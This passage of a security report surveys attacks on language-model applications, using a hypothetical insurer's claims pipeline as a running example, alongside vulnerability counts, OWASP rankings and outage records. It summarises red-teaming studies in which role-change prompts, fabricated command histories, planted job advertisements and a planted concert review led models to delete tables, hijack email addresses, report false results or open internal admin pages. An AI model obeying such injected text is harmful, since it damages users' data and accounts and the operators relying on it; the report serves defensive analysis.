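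LangChain's standard instructions did not forbid anything, so the attacker only had to ask for a table's contents or its deletion. When the researchers added an instruction never to change data, the model refused a blunt request to ignore it, but complied when the request gave it a new role and a made-up record of the same command succeeding. Another added instruction limited each user to their own data, but an attacker could get around it by claiming to be someone else.

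The attacks that use a stored advertisement are closer to the claims pipeline, because the attacker never has to use the chatbot. The text stays in the database until another person asks about jobs and LangChain passes it to the model with the other results. In one attack, the chatbot told that person that no jobs existed. When this attack failed on the agent, the answer either left out the hostile advertisement or listed it with the others.

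The email attack needs an agent because it takes more than one query. The agent replaced another user's email address with the attacker's, then ran the original search again and gave a normal answer, so the person who had asked about jobs would have seen nothing wrong. The attacker could then take over that user's account by requesting a new password.

Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six more models, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Llama 2. All seven models date from 2023, so their individual scores are outdated, but two of the failures are still informative. On PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the attack changed the email address as planned, but the model then either mentioned the change in its answer or repeated the update endlessly without answering. An attack on data can therefore also start a runaway loop that drives up an agent's bill. GPT-4 resisted the email attack in the first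 version of the study but not in the later one, which may be because the attack text had improved or the model was a different release.

The later version also covers five open-source applications, which the researchers ran on their own machines. Two hired security analysts each had up to three hours per application. The applications' designs allowed 23 attacks, counting each application separately for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the analysts carried out 22 of them. A model that the researchers had trained to write attack prompts carried out 11. It succeeded in nine of 11 cases against GPT-3.5 but only two of 12 against GPT-4, while the analysts succeeded in all 12 GPT-4 cases. An operator who runs only an automated test could easily conclude that a vulnerable application is safe.

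Where an attack was impossible, the application's code prevented it. Dataherald blocked every query that would change data, and Na2SQL ran exactly one query per question, so the email attack could not work on either, however persuasive the text. Five popular projects, two of them from the same code repository, are too few to show how common such designs are.

### Old web flaws with a model in between

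In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (August 2026), Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe how an attacker could reach each of eight classic web vulnerabilities through a model. They argue that the model usually carries the attacker's text to software that already has a flaw, rather than creating the flaw itself.

| Vulnerability | Downstream consumer | Possible harm | Evidence in the study |
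|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Database | Attacker reads or changes data | Experiments by Pedro and colleagues |
| Cross-site scripting | Browser | A script in the model's answer steals a login | Published case |
| Template injection | Program that fills in page templates | Attacker runs code on the server | Earlier research |
| Command injection | Command-line tool | Attacker runs system commands | Published flaw |
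| Missing ownership check | Order lookup | Chatbot reveals other customers' addresses | Published case |
| Cross-site request forgery | An assistant's long-term memory | A planted falsehood shapes later answers | Invented scenario |
| XML external entities | XML reader | Server reveals a private file | Invented scenario |
| Server-side request forgery | Tool that opens web addresses | Server opens internal pages for an outsider | New experiment |

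Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran a new test only for server-side request forgery. They built a concert-information site with Flask, a Python framework for web applications. The site's assistant had one tool, which opened any web address the model gave it. The same machine ran administration pages that the tool could reach but outsiders could not. An attacker who persuaded the assistant to open those pages could read users' details or delete accounts.

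The researchers tested seven models in April 2026 and made ten attempts per attack. In four attacks, the attacker wrote directly to the assistant. In the fifth, the attacker planted text in a concert review, which the assistant read when an innocent user asked about the concert. The researchers tried the planted review both without protection and with an added instruction that listed the permitted addresses.

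| Model | Find internal services | Read private data | Change data | Change data with no visible reply | Planted review, no list | Planted review, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
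| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same poorly secured website was highly vulnerable with Llama, but every attack failed when it used GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. Not all recent models resisted every attack. Gemini 3 Pro refused to look for internal services but changed data in all ten attempts.

No direct attack succeeded on any model whose instructions included the list of permitted addresses, though the tool itself could still open any address. On Llama, a planted review that falsely announced a change to the list succeeded every time. Without the list, the rate had been six in ten, but the review used there didn't contain the announcement. Either the list or the announcement could explain the difference, so Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's inference that the list made Llama more vulnerable doesn't follow.

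The scores are also less precise than they look. Each attack was tried ten times in a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier replies. Claude's refusals became shorter over the conversation, which suggests that the earlier refusals influenced the later ones. In four of the five attacks, an attempt counted as a success only if the assistant both opened the page and repeated the result, so an attempt that made it delete an account without saying so would have counted as a failure.

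The researchers also tried techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues on the newer models, without success. They did not try to improve the techniques, so the failure is evidence that the old wording no longer works, but a determined attacker might still succeed.

### Frameworks that run the model's code

Some frameworks answer a question by having the model write a short program and then running it. This helps with calculations that a model may get wrong on its own, such as the average repair cost in a spreadsheet. It can also let an attacker who controls the model's output run code on the server, a flaw known as remote code execution (RCE). Liu, Deng and colleagues looked for this flaw and reported their findings in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2023), which they presented at the CCS security conference in October 2024.

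Their program, LLMSmith, searches a framework's source code for paths from a function that accepts a user's question to one that executes code. It found 51 such paths in 11 frameworks, and 44 of them could run arbitrary code. From these the researchers identified 20 flaws. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one let an attacker read and write files. Developers confirmed 17 of the flaws. The paper attributes the flaws to 11 frameworks, but its breakdown lists none for AutoGPT, which ran the model's code in a container, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. Other researchers had already found a way out of that container.

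Liu and colleagues then tested 51 live applications that might contain such flaws. They broke into 17, running their own code on 16 and injecting database queries on one. They could take control of the server on 14, and could also gain full administrator rights on four of those. Unlike the database and concert-site experiments, these tests attacked public services that the researchers did not run.

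The researchers chose these applications because they were likely to use vulnerable functions, so the one-in-three success rate does not represent applications in general. The rate also does not measure how well the applications defended themselves, because of the 34 on which the attack failed, 13 malfunctioned during the test and 10 could not run code at all. Excluding those 23, the attack succeeded on 17 of 28.

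Seven of the 16 applications ran the attacker's code without any special technique. On another seven, the researchers first had to get around the model's instructions or safety training, and on two they had to get around restrictions on the code. Long built-in instructions sometimes protected a framework by accident, because a short hostile request had little effect among them. A few applications ran the model's code in the user's browser, so an attacker could run code only on their own computer. This approach was slow and supported fewer code libraries.

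The claims pipeline never runs code from the model, but it would if the insurer gave its staff an assistant that writes programs to compare repair estimates. Even then, a garage could not exploit most of the flaws, because they needed a hostile question from the user and it could supply only the estimates.

### Malformed output and false output

The attacks described so far make a downstream program take dramatic actions. An attacker can also cause problems with output that the program cannot read, or with false output that it can.

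According to Pedro and colleagues, LangChain expects model output in a strict format, and any deviation can cause errors and stop it. The weakest of their models caused such errors without an attacker, by calling tools that did not exist or writing a query in the wrong field. At the insurer, an email that provokes a long answer could cause the same kind of error. If the insurer caps answers at 500 tokens to control costs, a wordy accident description could reach the cap, leaving an incomplete record that the database program rejects.

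As with a refusal, the pipeline may make up to nine attempts. Nine answers of 500 tokens cost about 1.4 cents, and if each one hits the cap, the customer still has no decision. But the insurer's error log contains nine failures, so an operator can find the problem.

An attack can target the program that reads the model's formatted output. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a remote code execution flaw in the part of vLLM that interprets tool calls from the Qwen3-Coder model.

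False output follows every rule but contains a wrong value. Suppose the customer with the dented door claims $400, and the insurer pays claims under $1,000 without human review. The database program checks that each record has a policy number of the right length, a valid date, a numeric amount and one of the three permitted recommendations.

| Record from the model | Format check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
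| Ends before the recommendation | Rejects | No decision until someone intervenes |
| Amount in words | Rejects | No decision until someone intervenes |
| Amount of $950, recommendation to pay | Accepts | The insurer pays $550 too much |
| Another customer's policy number | Accepts | The claim goes on the wrong customer's record |
| Recommendation to refuse an honest claim | Accepts | The customer gets no money |

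A format check compares the record with a set of rules. It can't verify whether the dent costs $400 or $950 to repair, since that depends on the car and the garage, which aren't in the record. Stricter rules don't help much, because an attacker who knows the $1,000 limit can stay below it.

The insurer could detect some false values by comparing them with other data it holds, such as the policy number with the sender's email address, or the amount with the repair estimate. Checking the amount this way fails if the attacker is the garage that wrote the estimate. The recommendation is harder still to check, because the insurer relies on the model to produce it and has no stored answer to compare it with.

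In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) matched OWASP's ten risks for language models with entries in CWE, a public catalogue of types of software weakness. They found counterparts for unsafe handling of a model's output but none for misinformation. They attribute the missing counterpart to the fact that misinformation comes from how models generate text rather than from a programming error.

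The fake report that no jobs existed is the clearest experimental example of false output. It was an ordinary sentence, and neither the job seeker nor the employers received an error message. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a scenario closer to the insurer's problem but did not test it. A forged request would store the attacker's payment details in an assistant's memory, and the assistant would later present them as correct. A format check on the account number would not detect the substitution.

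None of these experiments had a model fill in a record like the insurer's, so they don't measure how often an attack would produce a false approval. The 60% and 100% rates for the job website come from GPT-3.5 writing free-text answers, and would be a poor estimate for a current model choosing among three recommendations.

### What an attacker would need at the insurer

The chatbot on the job website could delete tables because its database connection had permission to do so. Pedro and colleagues deliberately left its permissions unrestricted to see whether the model alone would prevent attacks. Read-only access would have stopped four of the seven attacks. The insurer's database program cannot have read-only access because it has to add claims, but it does not need to delete tables or edit customers' email addresses. Removing those permissions would limit the damage from a hostile query,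 but it would not stop a false recommendation to pay, because the payment program needs permission to request payments.

How much of the command the model writes also matters. The job website's model wrote the whole query, while the insurer's model only fills in fields and a conventional program builds the command around them. Prepared statements, a standard safeguard, block the earlier attack through the policy number by fixing the command in advance and treating the field purely as data. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note that prepared statements are not enough when the model writes the query itself.

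David C warns in an article for the NCSC that treating prompt injection as a form of SQL injection can severely undermine defences. In the claims pipeline, for example, a prepared statement would stop a hostile policy number from deleting the claims table, but it would store a false amount of $950 like any other number.

Automatic action is the condition that the insurer most clearly meets, because it sends payments below $1,000 without human review. A hostile database query may also run without review, but Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues say in *Words Become SQL* (2025) that public reports of customer databases lost this way remain rare. They suggest that limited disclosure and the novelty of such systems may be part of the reason.

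That leaves the model's own resistance, which the same article calls incidental and not a dependable defence. In the 2026 results, this resistance varied widely, with attacks on the same website succeeding anywhere from zero to ten times out of ten. Even zero successes in ten attempts is weak evidence of resistance. If the attempts had been independent, that result would still be compatible with a true success rate of about one in four. An attacker can also send many emails. Text with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

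An insurer may not always be running the model it tested, because its pipeline might switch to a cheaper open model when the usual one is slow or unavailable. An attacker who cannot manipulate the usual model could overload that model's server, then send a hostile claim while the weaker model is making the decisions.

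## Counts of known flaws and expert rankings

The experiments described so far used systems that researchers had built themselves or chosen because an attack looked likely to work. To learn how common such weaknesses are in the software companies install, researchers count reported flaws. OWASP ranks the risks, mainly by asking practitioners which ones matter most.

### How 4,157 reports became 529 flaws

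Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, counted reported flaws in open-source software for building and running language models. (This is a different team from the one that designed Fill and Squeeze.) They searched GitHub for popular, active projects, discarded tutorials and books, and kept 567. They gathered 4,157 reports from two public catalogues, four security companies and huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software.

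The researchers removed reports from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, reports about other software, and duplicates. Two researchers labelled the remaining 597 by hand, and a third settled disagreements. They kept 529 flaws in 77 projects. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two labellers scored 0.65 on their first batch and 0.91 after they clarified the rules.

The count depends heavily on where people look for flaws. Huntr, a platform that pays bug hunters, supplied 348 of the 529, about two-thirds. The other 490 projects have no flaws in the count, which may mean that they are sound or that nobody has searched them. Many flaws also never reach a catalogue. AgentDoS alone found 36 resource flaws, most of them without CVE entries, while Wang and colleagues list only 23 flaws of that type across all 77 projects.

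Public catalogues of known flaws don't cover private code. If the insurer's own claims program pays whatever the model recommends, they are unlikely to list that as a flaw, because nobody else runs the program.

### Mostly ordinary bugs

About half of the 529 flaws were in applications and the tools for building them, and 43% were in software for training, running and monitoring models. Applications and web front ends had 210 flaws, or ten per project, while software for serving models, which includes vLLM, had 21 across nine projects. If an insurer runs its own model, the web page where staff manage it may therefore be more likely to have a known flaw than the inference server.

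| Kind of flaw | Number | Specific to language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 121 | No |
| Injection of scripts, commands or queries without a model's involvement | 91 | No |
| Missing or faulty access control | 76 | No |
| Uncontrolled use of memory, processor time or other resources | 23 | No |
| Other ordinary flaws | 120 | No |
| Unsafe handling of model files, prompt templates or data | 54 | Yes |
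| Model output used without proper checks | 24 | Yes |
| Weak access control or unsafe parts in model-management workflows | 16 | Yes |
| Unsafe communication between machines that train a model together | 4 | Yes |

Wang and colleagues classified a flaw as specific to language models if it arose from features such as model files, prompt templates or generated output. Only 98 flaws, or 18.5%, met this definition. Most of the software is web software that handles models, and its programmers make mistakes that are common in web software.

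Even 18.5% is a high estimate. It includes 28 cases in which loading a hostile model file can run hidden code, a well-known weakness of certain file formats, and the 16 workflow flaws, which the researchers trace to traditional attack routes. Without these two groups, the share falls to about 10%.

The 24 output flaws correspond to the experiments on databases, browsers and code. Prompt injection led to code or command injection in 11 cases and to SQL injection in five. In the rest, it let an attacker manipulate files (four), run a script in someone's browser (three) or make the server open an address (one). One of the code flaws was in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, which ran Python code that the model had written. The paper's example of SQL injection is a LangChain component that queries Neo4j, a database with a different query language, so the label isn't limited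 to SQL.

Eleven is surprisingly low, given that Liu and colleagues alone reported 19 remote code execution flaws in 2023, within the period of the count. The gap probably comes from which reports reached the catalogues and how the labellers sorted them. The 24 cases confirm that popular software has trusted model output too readily, but they are a poor measure of how often it does.

### One web request that exhausts a server

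An inference server is also a web server, and an attacker can bring it down without involving the model. OSV's *vLLM API endpoints vulnerable to Denial of Service Attacks* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, describes such a case (CVE-2025-48956). Web requests include headers, which hold information such as the type of reply the sender accepts. In vLLM from version 0.1.0 until the fix in 0.10.1.1, one request with an extremely large header could use up the server's memory, potentially crashing it or leaving it unresponsive.

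The header attack did not require a login. It also didn't have to make the model generate any output, so a cap on tokens would not have helped. An attacker who could reach a server over the network could stop it with a single free request, whereas Fill and Squeeze needed dozens of paid requests to slow one.

The header flaw is much easier to fix, though, because an operator only has to install the new version. The Fill and Squeeze experiments ran on vLLM 0.11.2, which already contained that fix. One tenant could still crowd out the others because the scheduler was working as designed. A catalogue that lists bugs by affected and repaired versions has no obvious place for that kind of weakness.

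OSV also records the ratings behind the flaw's severity score. The attack is simple, works remotely, and needs no privileges or user action. It has a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity. Under the standard scoring formula, these ratings give 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high. The formula doesn't include financial loss, so a denial-of-wallet attack that cost the insurer thousands of dollars while every server kept running would score little or nothing.

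A model file can also crash the server that loads it. Wang and colleagues describe a flaw in ggml, a library for running models, that an invalid or corrupted file could trigger. The program tried to reserve memory for a name in the file and, when that failed, continued as if it had succeeded. A claimant who can only send emails could not exploit this flaw, but someone who publishes models for others to download might.

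### How many running services have these flaws

A flaw matters more if many people run the affected software where strangers can reach it. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for services running the 21 projects affected by the 233 flaws that attackers could exploit remotely. FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, listed 353,211 such services, of which 63,243 responded. Judging by version numbers, 28,870 of the services that responded (45.6%) had at least one of the flaws. Three projects accounted for 91.6% of the vulnerable services: Ollama (which runs models), Open WebUI (a chat interface) and Dify (a tool for building applications).

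The number of known flaws (CVE entries) in a project was a poor guide to the number of vulnerable services. AnythingLLM had nearly 50 known flaws, but only about 50 of its 1,344 responding services ran an affected version. Ollama had only 17, but 5,534 of its 8,103 responding services were vulnerable.

The researchers also counted 133,411 combinations of a service and a flaw that affected it, or between four and five for each vulnerable service. More than 70% were rated high or critical in severity. The researchers tied 81,294 of the combinations to important harms. Of these, 62% could make the service unavailable, a larger share than for any other harm. However, the paper's abstract mentions only damage to models, exposure of data and abuse of graphics processors.

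These figures describe opportunities for attack. A version number can be wrong, and some of the machines may belong to hobbyists whose service nobody else depends on. A company's pipeline on a private network would not appear in the search, even if it ran the same outdated software.

### A vote checked against incident records

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers risks that have no CVE entry, including wrong answers and excessive bills. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition in August. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. The project tested that judgement against thousands of real incidents for this edition, according to OWASP's September announcement.

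Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, gave the exact numbers to ReversingLabs, a software security company. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automated classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The vote still supplied three-quarters of the final weight and the records one-quarter, so that one unusual year of data would not override the project's members.

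| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (system prompt leakage in 2025) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

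Calling some of these records "incidents" is misleading, because a vulnerability database lists flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. The records also share some biases with the count by Wang and colleagues, since both draw on public vulnerability databases. The choice of databases can also affect the ranking, because a collection of AI harms is likely to contain many wrong answers and few attacks on inference servers.

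Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used incident records alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent it, so few successful attacks become public. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by a company that sells security testing, calls the low count a measure of defensive spending. That may be true, but the count would also be low if few attackers tried, or if the classifiers filed successful attacks under the damage they caused. Incident records cannot show which explanation is correct without figures for failed attempts.

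The stated weights do not fully explain prompt injection's first place either. It came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the records, so if the project had simply averaged the ranks using those weights, it would score at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Sensitive information disclosure, the one entry on which Invicti found full agreement between vote and records, would score 2 and take first place if it came second in both. The project must therefore have combined more detailed data than ranks, such as vote totals, or adjusted the result in some other way.

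### Why unbounded consumption rose

Unbounded consumption includes denial of service and denial of wallet. Invicti reports that the 2026 entry emphasizes cost more, because an attacker can trigger expensive computation while spending almost nothing.

Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a post by another security company, attributes the rise from tenth to sixth to the practitioners' vote. The rise is therefore stronger evidence of practitioners' worry about large bills than of more frequent attacks. It may well reflect accidents, since an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget just as an attacker can, according to what Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs. The overruns that Khan collected are examples.

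The category also covers several problems. The scenarios in OWASP's 2025 entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, include very large inputs, floods of requests and requests designed to trigger the most resource-intensive processing. The 2026 entry also covers attackers who copy a model by querying it repeatedly, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An operator can't tell from the category's rank which of these is the main concern, and each needs a different defence.

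### Why improper output handling fell

Improper output handling means that a downstream program uses a model's output without checking it. In the 2023–24 edition, OWASP's *LLM02* ranked it second under the name "insecure output handling". It fell to fifth in 2025 and to last in 2026, the largest drop on that year's list.

The entry's fall in the ranking does not show that the flaw now does less harm or causes fewer incidents, because incident records first counted toward the ranking in 2026. Invicti notes that the entry's scope has also grown to include output that controls a programmer's terminal and links that an application opens automatically.

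Better frameworks could also explain the fall. If a framework isolates the model's code or blocks queries that change data, fewer applications inherit the flaw. Some of the applications in the earlier experiments had such protections, but no count compares these protections in old and new frameworks. This explanation would also make the ranking seem inconsistent, because OWASP treats successful defence as a reason to keep prompt injection in first place, and the same reasoning would have kept output handling higher.

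Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that other risks had simply become more urgent, and called the fall "a relative move on a crowded list". The ranks only partly support this. Excessive agency, unbounded consumption and misinformation climbed past output handling, moving it from fifth to eighth. It also fell two more places, behind hidden context exposure and vector and embedding weaknesses, although both of those slipped a place themselves. OWASP had widened the scope of hidden context exposure but not that of vector and embedding weaknesses, so something must have lowered output handling relative to the latter.

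The same events may now also fall under other headings. OWASP defines excessive agency as damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a model. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* includes the example of output that goes straight into a system command. An agent that deletes files after reading a hostile document fits both descriptions, as well as prompt injection. As agents replace simple applications, people who once blamed the unchecked output may now blame the agent's permissions.

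Suppose a garage hides an instruction in its estimate and the insurer pays $950 for a $400 dent. One analyst could classify the case as prompt injection because of the hidden text. Another could choose excessive agency because the payment needed no human review, and a third could choose misinformation because the record was false. Improper output handling might be the least likely choice, since the database program checked the record's format and found no errors.

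## Outages and attacks recorded at running services

Providers' incident records are more direct evidence of attacks than catalogues of flaws or expert votes. But the main studies of these records don't report what share of incidents were attacks, because the researchers classified incidents by what broke, not by whether someone broke it deliberately.

### What providers' incident records contain

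Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. (This is not the team behind NaturalSloth.) Microsoft hosts OpenAI's GPT models, among others, for business customers. The records cover hundreds of thousands of incidents, most of them minor. The researchers read a smaller set of severe incidents by hand to find their causes, but company policy kept them from publishing how many.

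| Main cause | Share of severe incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as faulty processors or networks | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Code bugs | 21.5% |
| Customers' use of the service | 14.1% |
| Operators' mistakes | 12.7% |

One incident clearly involved a malicious user, who got around an image model's batch-size limit. Engineers blocked the user and enforced a maximum. In other cases, a single customer's requests used so many resources that the service overloaded, and engineers slowed that customer's requests. The researchers don't say whether any of those customers meant harm.

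Most attacks would probably fall under customers' use of the service, but 14.1% is not a reliable upper limit because each incident was assigned only one main cause. A missing check on batch size, for example, could equally count as a code bug.

About half of the severe incidents slowed a service or made it partly unavailable. Another 14.5% produced invalid output, and in about a quarter of those a content filter malfunctioned, either letting harmful text through or blocking valid requests. These filters therefore disrupt real services even without an attack. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of all the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Engineers also took about 1.7 times as long to contain the AI incidents as those in the other services.

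*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 severe incidents at a Microsoft inference service between April and June 2025. The program that runs the models failed in 94 of them. Timeouts made up about 40% of those failures and exhausted resources 29%, which together is about 65 incidents, or 42% of the total. Fill and Squeeze causes the same symptoms in the laboratory, but so does ordinary heavy traffic on a running service.

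An outage can be hard to tell from an attack. In one case, some requests sent during bursts of traffic had unusually high sampling parameters, the settings that control how a model picks its next token, and these requests overwhelmed the servers. The engineers limited those settings, capped the number of waiting tokens and slowed individual clients. They would have responded to an attack in much the same way, but the researchers do not mention an attacker.

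In another case, an overloaded speech model sometimes produced malformed sequences, and the programs that parsed them returned errors. An attacker who only floods a server could therefore also break downstream programs that have enough capacity themselves. The front end also reported timeouts on long requests that the model later completed, which is the wasted work that the calculations on retries assumed.

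A quarter of the incidents in April 2025 took more than about 32 hours to contain, and a quarter of those in May took more than about 49 hours. Almost all the incidents (96%) affected a single endpoint, the address customers use to reach one model.

### What providers tell the public

Outsiders have to rely on status pages to study outages at AI services. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers 542 incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published by the end of August 2024. The median incident lasted 1.32 hours for ChatGPT and 0.93 hours for Claude. More than 90% of incidents ended within ten hours, but 6 to 8% lasted over a day. ChatGPT had an outage on about 11% of days, and Claude on about 7%.

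If an insurer received 1,000 claims a day, a ChatGPT incident of median length that stopped every request would delay about 55 of them. The disruption would be minor as long as the claims stayed in the queue and the retries didn't multiply.

Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were more common on weekdays, and all three companies had the most between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. Either heavy use or engineers releasing changes during working hours would explain this pattern. The companies published an explanation afterwards for only 33 of the 537 incidents in the final analysis (about 6%), which is too few to determine the cause of the pattern or the share of incidents caused by attacks.

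Newer counts rely on user complaints. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the network-testing company Ookla counted days on which US users filed more than ten times a service's median number of complaints on Ookla's site Downdetector. Four major AI apps had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. A service that normally draws few complaints reaches the threshold more easily, so the comparison between services is rough.

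IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* attributes the rise to rapid growth, cloud failures and complex agents. But a complaint shows only that a service failed for someone, so an attack would look the same as any other failure in these figures.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 is much better documented, because the company published a detailed account the same day. Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors. Its bot-management system uses a machine-learning classifier to score how likely each request is to come from a program, and website owners decide which scores to block. The classifier depends on a file that lists its "features", the traits of a request that it uses to calculate the score. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network so that the classifier can keep up with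 new bots.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access rights on the database. The query had always returned the columns of one set of tables, but it now also returned duplicate columns from a second set. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the file doubled in size and exceeded a limit of 200 features. However, the classifier normally used about 60 features, and doubling them would give only about 120, which is below the limit. The limit existed because the proxy, the program that passes traffic through the network, reserves memory for the features in advance.

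Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one at the time, and the two versions failed differently:

- The new proxy crashed, because its code did not handle the error. Visitors to the affected websites saw an error page.
- The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Website owners who blocked likely bots also turned away large numbers of real people. Those whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing.

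In the claims pipeline, the crash would correspond to a record that the database program rejects, and the zero to a false record that it accepts. An operator who watched only for error pages would have missed the second kind of failure.

Cloudflare's engineers first suspected a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, a flood of traffic from many machines at once, partly because the network repeatedly recovered and failed again, which internal errors rarely cause. This happened because the engineers had updated only part of the database cluster, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one. They also suspected an attack because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, happened to go down at the same time, and because there had been a series of very large DDoS attacks shortly before.

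Cloudflare's team spent the first hour and a half on a storage service that had shown the earliest symptoms, and tried measures such as limiting accounts. By 13:37 they were confident that the bot-management file had triggered the outage. They stopped the system from producing new files, inserted an older one by hand and restored most traffic by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare does not estimate how long the mistaken suspicion delayed the recovery.

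Other Cloudflare products responded differently to losing a component, depending on their design. The login service Access failed closed, so people who were already logged in could continue, but most others got an error page and never reached the application. The email filter came closer to failing open. It kept processing messages without one of its sources on senders' reputations and caught less spam. The engineers manually went back to an older file, which a system that fails stale does automatically.

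After the file was fixed, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the customer dashboard from about 14:40 to 15:30, until engineers added capacity.

*Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by Cisco's network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, reports that some website owners redirected visitors straight to their own servers before Cloudflare had fixed the outage. This made the social network X reachable again, but the network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds, while the delay from Seattle rose only from 4.1 to 8.3. Bypassing Cloudflare also removed its bot filter, so an attacker who wanted the filter gone could have taken advantage of the outage without having caused it.

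The affected services included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes. A pipeline whose operator was not a Cloudflare customer could therefore lose access to its model because of a duplicated list in Cloudflare's bot filter. Cloudflare has since promised to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks user input.

### Three AI services on one morning

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, all failed within about an hour and a half of each other. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* give these times and explanations:

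| Service | Start (UTC) | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | About three and a half hours later for some services | An outage at the Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | Fix at 15:17, then a second period of errors | A routing error |
| Gemini | No official time | No official time | None, as Google had not acknowledged an incident |

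SpaceXAI apologised for the Memphis outage to its "compute partners", companies that run their own software on its processors (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic is one of its customers. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June, citing Bloomberg, that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis.

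A link between Claude's outage and Grok's is therefore plausible. The two began seven minutes apart, and Anthropic blamed infrastructure. But Anthropic did not name an outside provider, and a company of its size may run its models in several places. CircleID calls Grok's outage the earliest confirmed failure, although the times it reports show Claude's errors starting first. Status pages often give approximate times, so a seven-minute gap is weak evidence of which failure came first.

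OpenAI's outage seems less likely to have shared a cause with the others. It began more than an hour later, and the company traced it to its own routing error. Users who had lost Claude and Grok may have moved to ChatGPT and added to its load, but OpenAI did not mention this in its explanation. The public status pages of Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare showed no major incident that could have linked the three outages. None of the three AI companies blamed an attack.

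Different services can fail at the same time by coincidence. At the outage rates Chu and colleagues measured, ChatGPT and Claude would both fail on the same day nearly three times a year even if their failures were unrelated. Three services failing on the same morning should be rarer.

Chu and colleagues found no correlation between providers' outages and suggested that users keep one company's service as a backup for another's. This seems slightly optimistic, because in their own data ChatGPT also had an outage on 7 of Claude's 29 outage days, and chance alone would produce about three. The count is small, and part of the excess arises because both services fail more often on weekdays. A backup would still have helped on the other 22 days. On 3 September, an insurer that switched from Claude to ChatGPT would have had a working backup for the first 80 minutes and then lost it.

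Zahn (2026), in *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, puts total downtime over the 90 days to early September at 8 hours for ChatGPT (about 0.4% of the time) and 13 hours for Claude (about 0.6%).

### Floods of traffic

OpenAI has reported at least one apparent attack on ChatGPT. On 8 November 2023, two days after the company announced new products at its first developer conference, ChatGPT and its API for developers repeatedly went down. Chief executive Sam Altman first warned of instability because demand had far exceeded expectations. That evening, OpenAI attributed the outages on its status page to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack".

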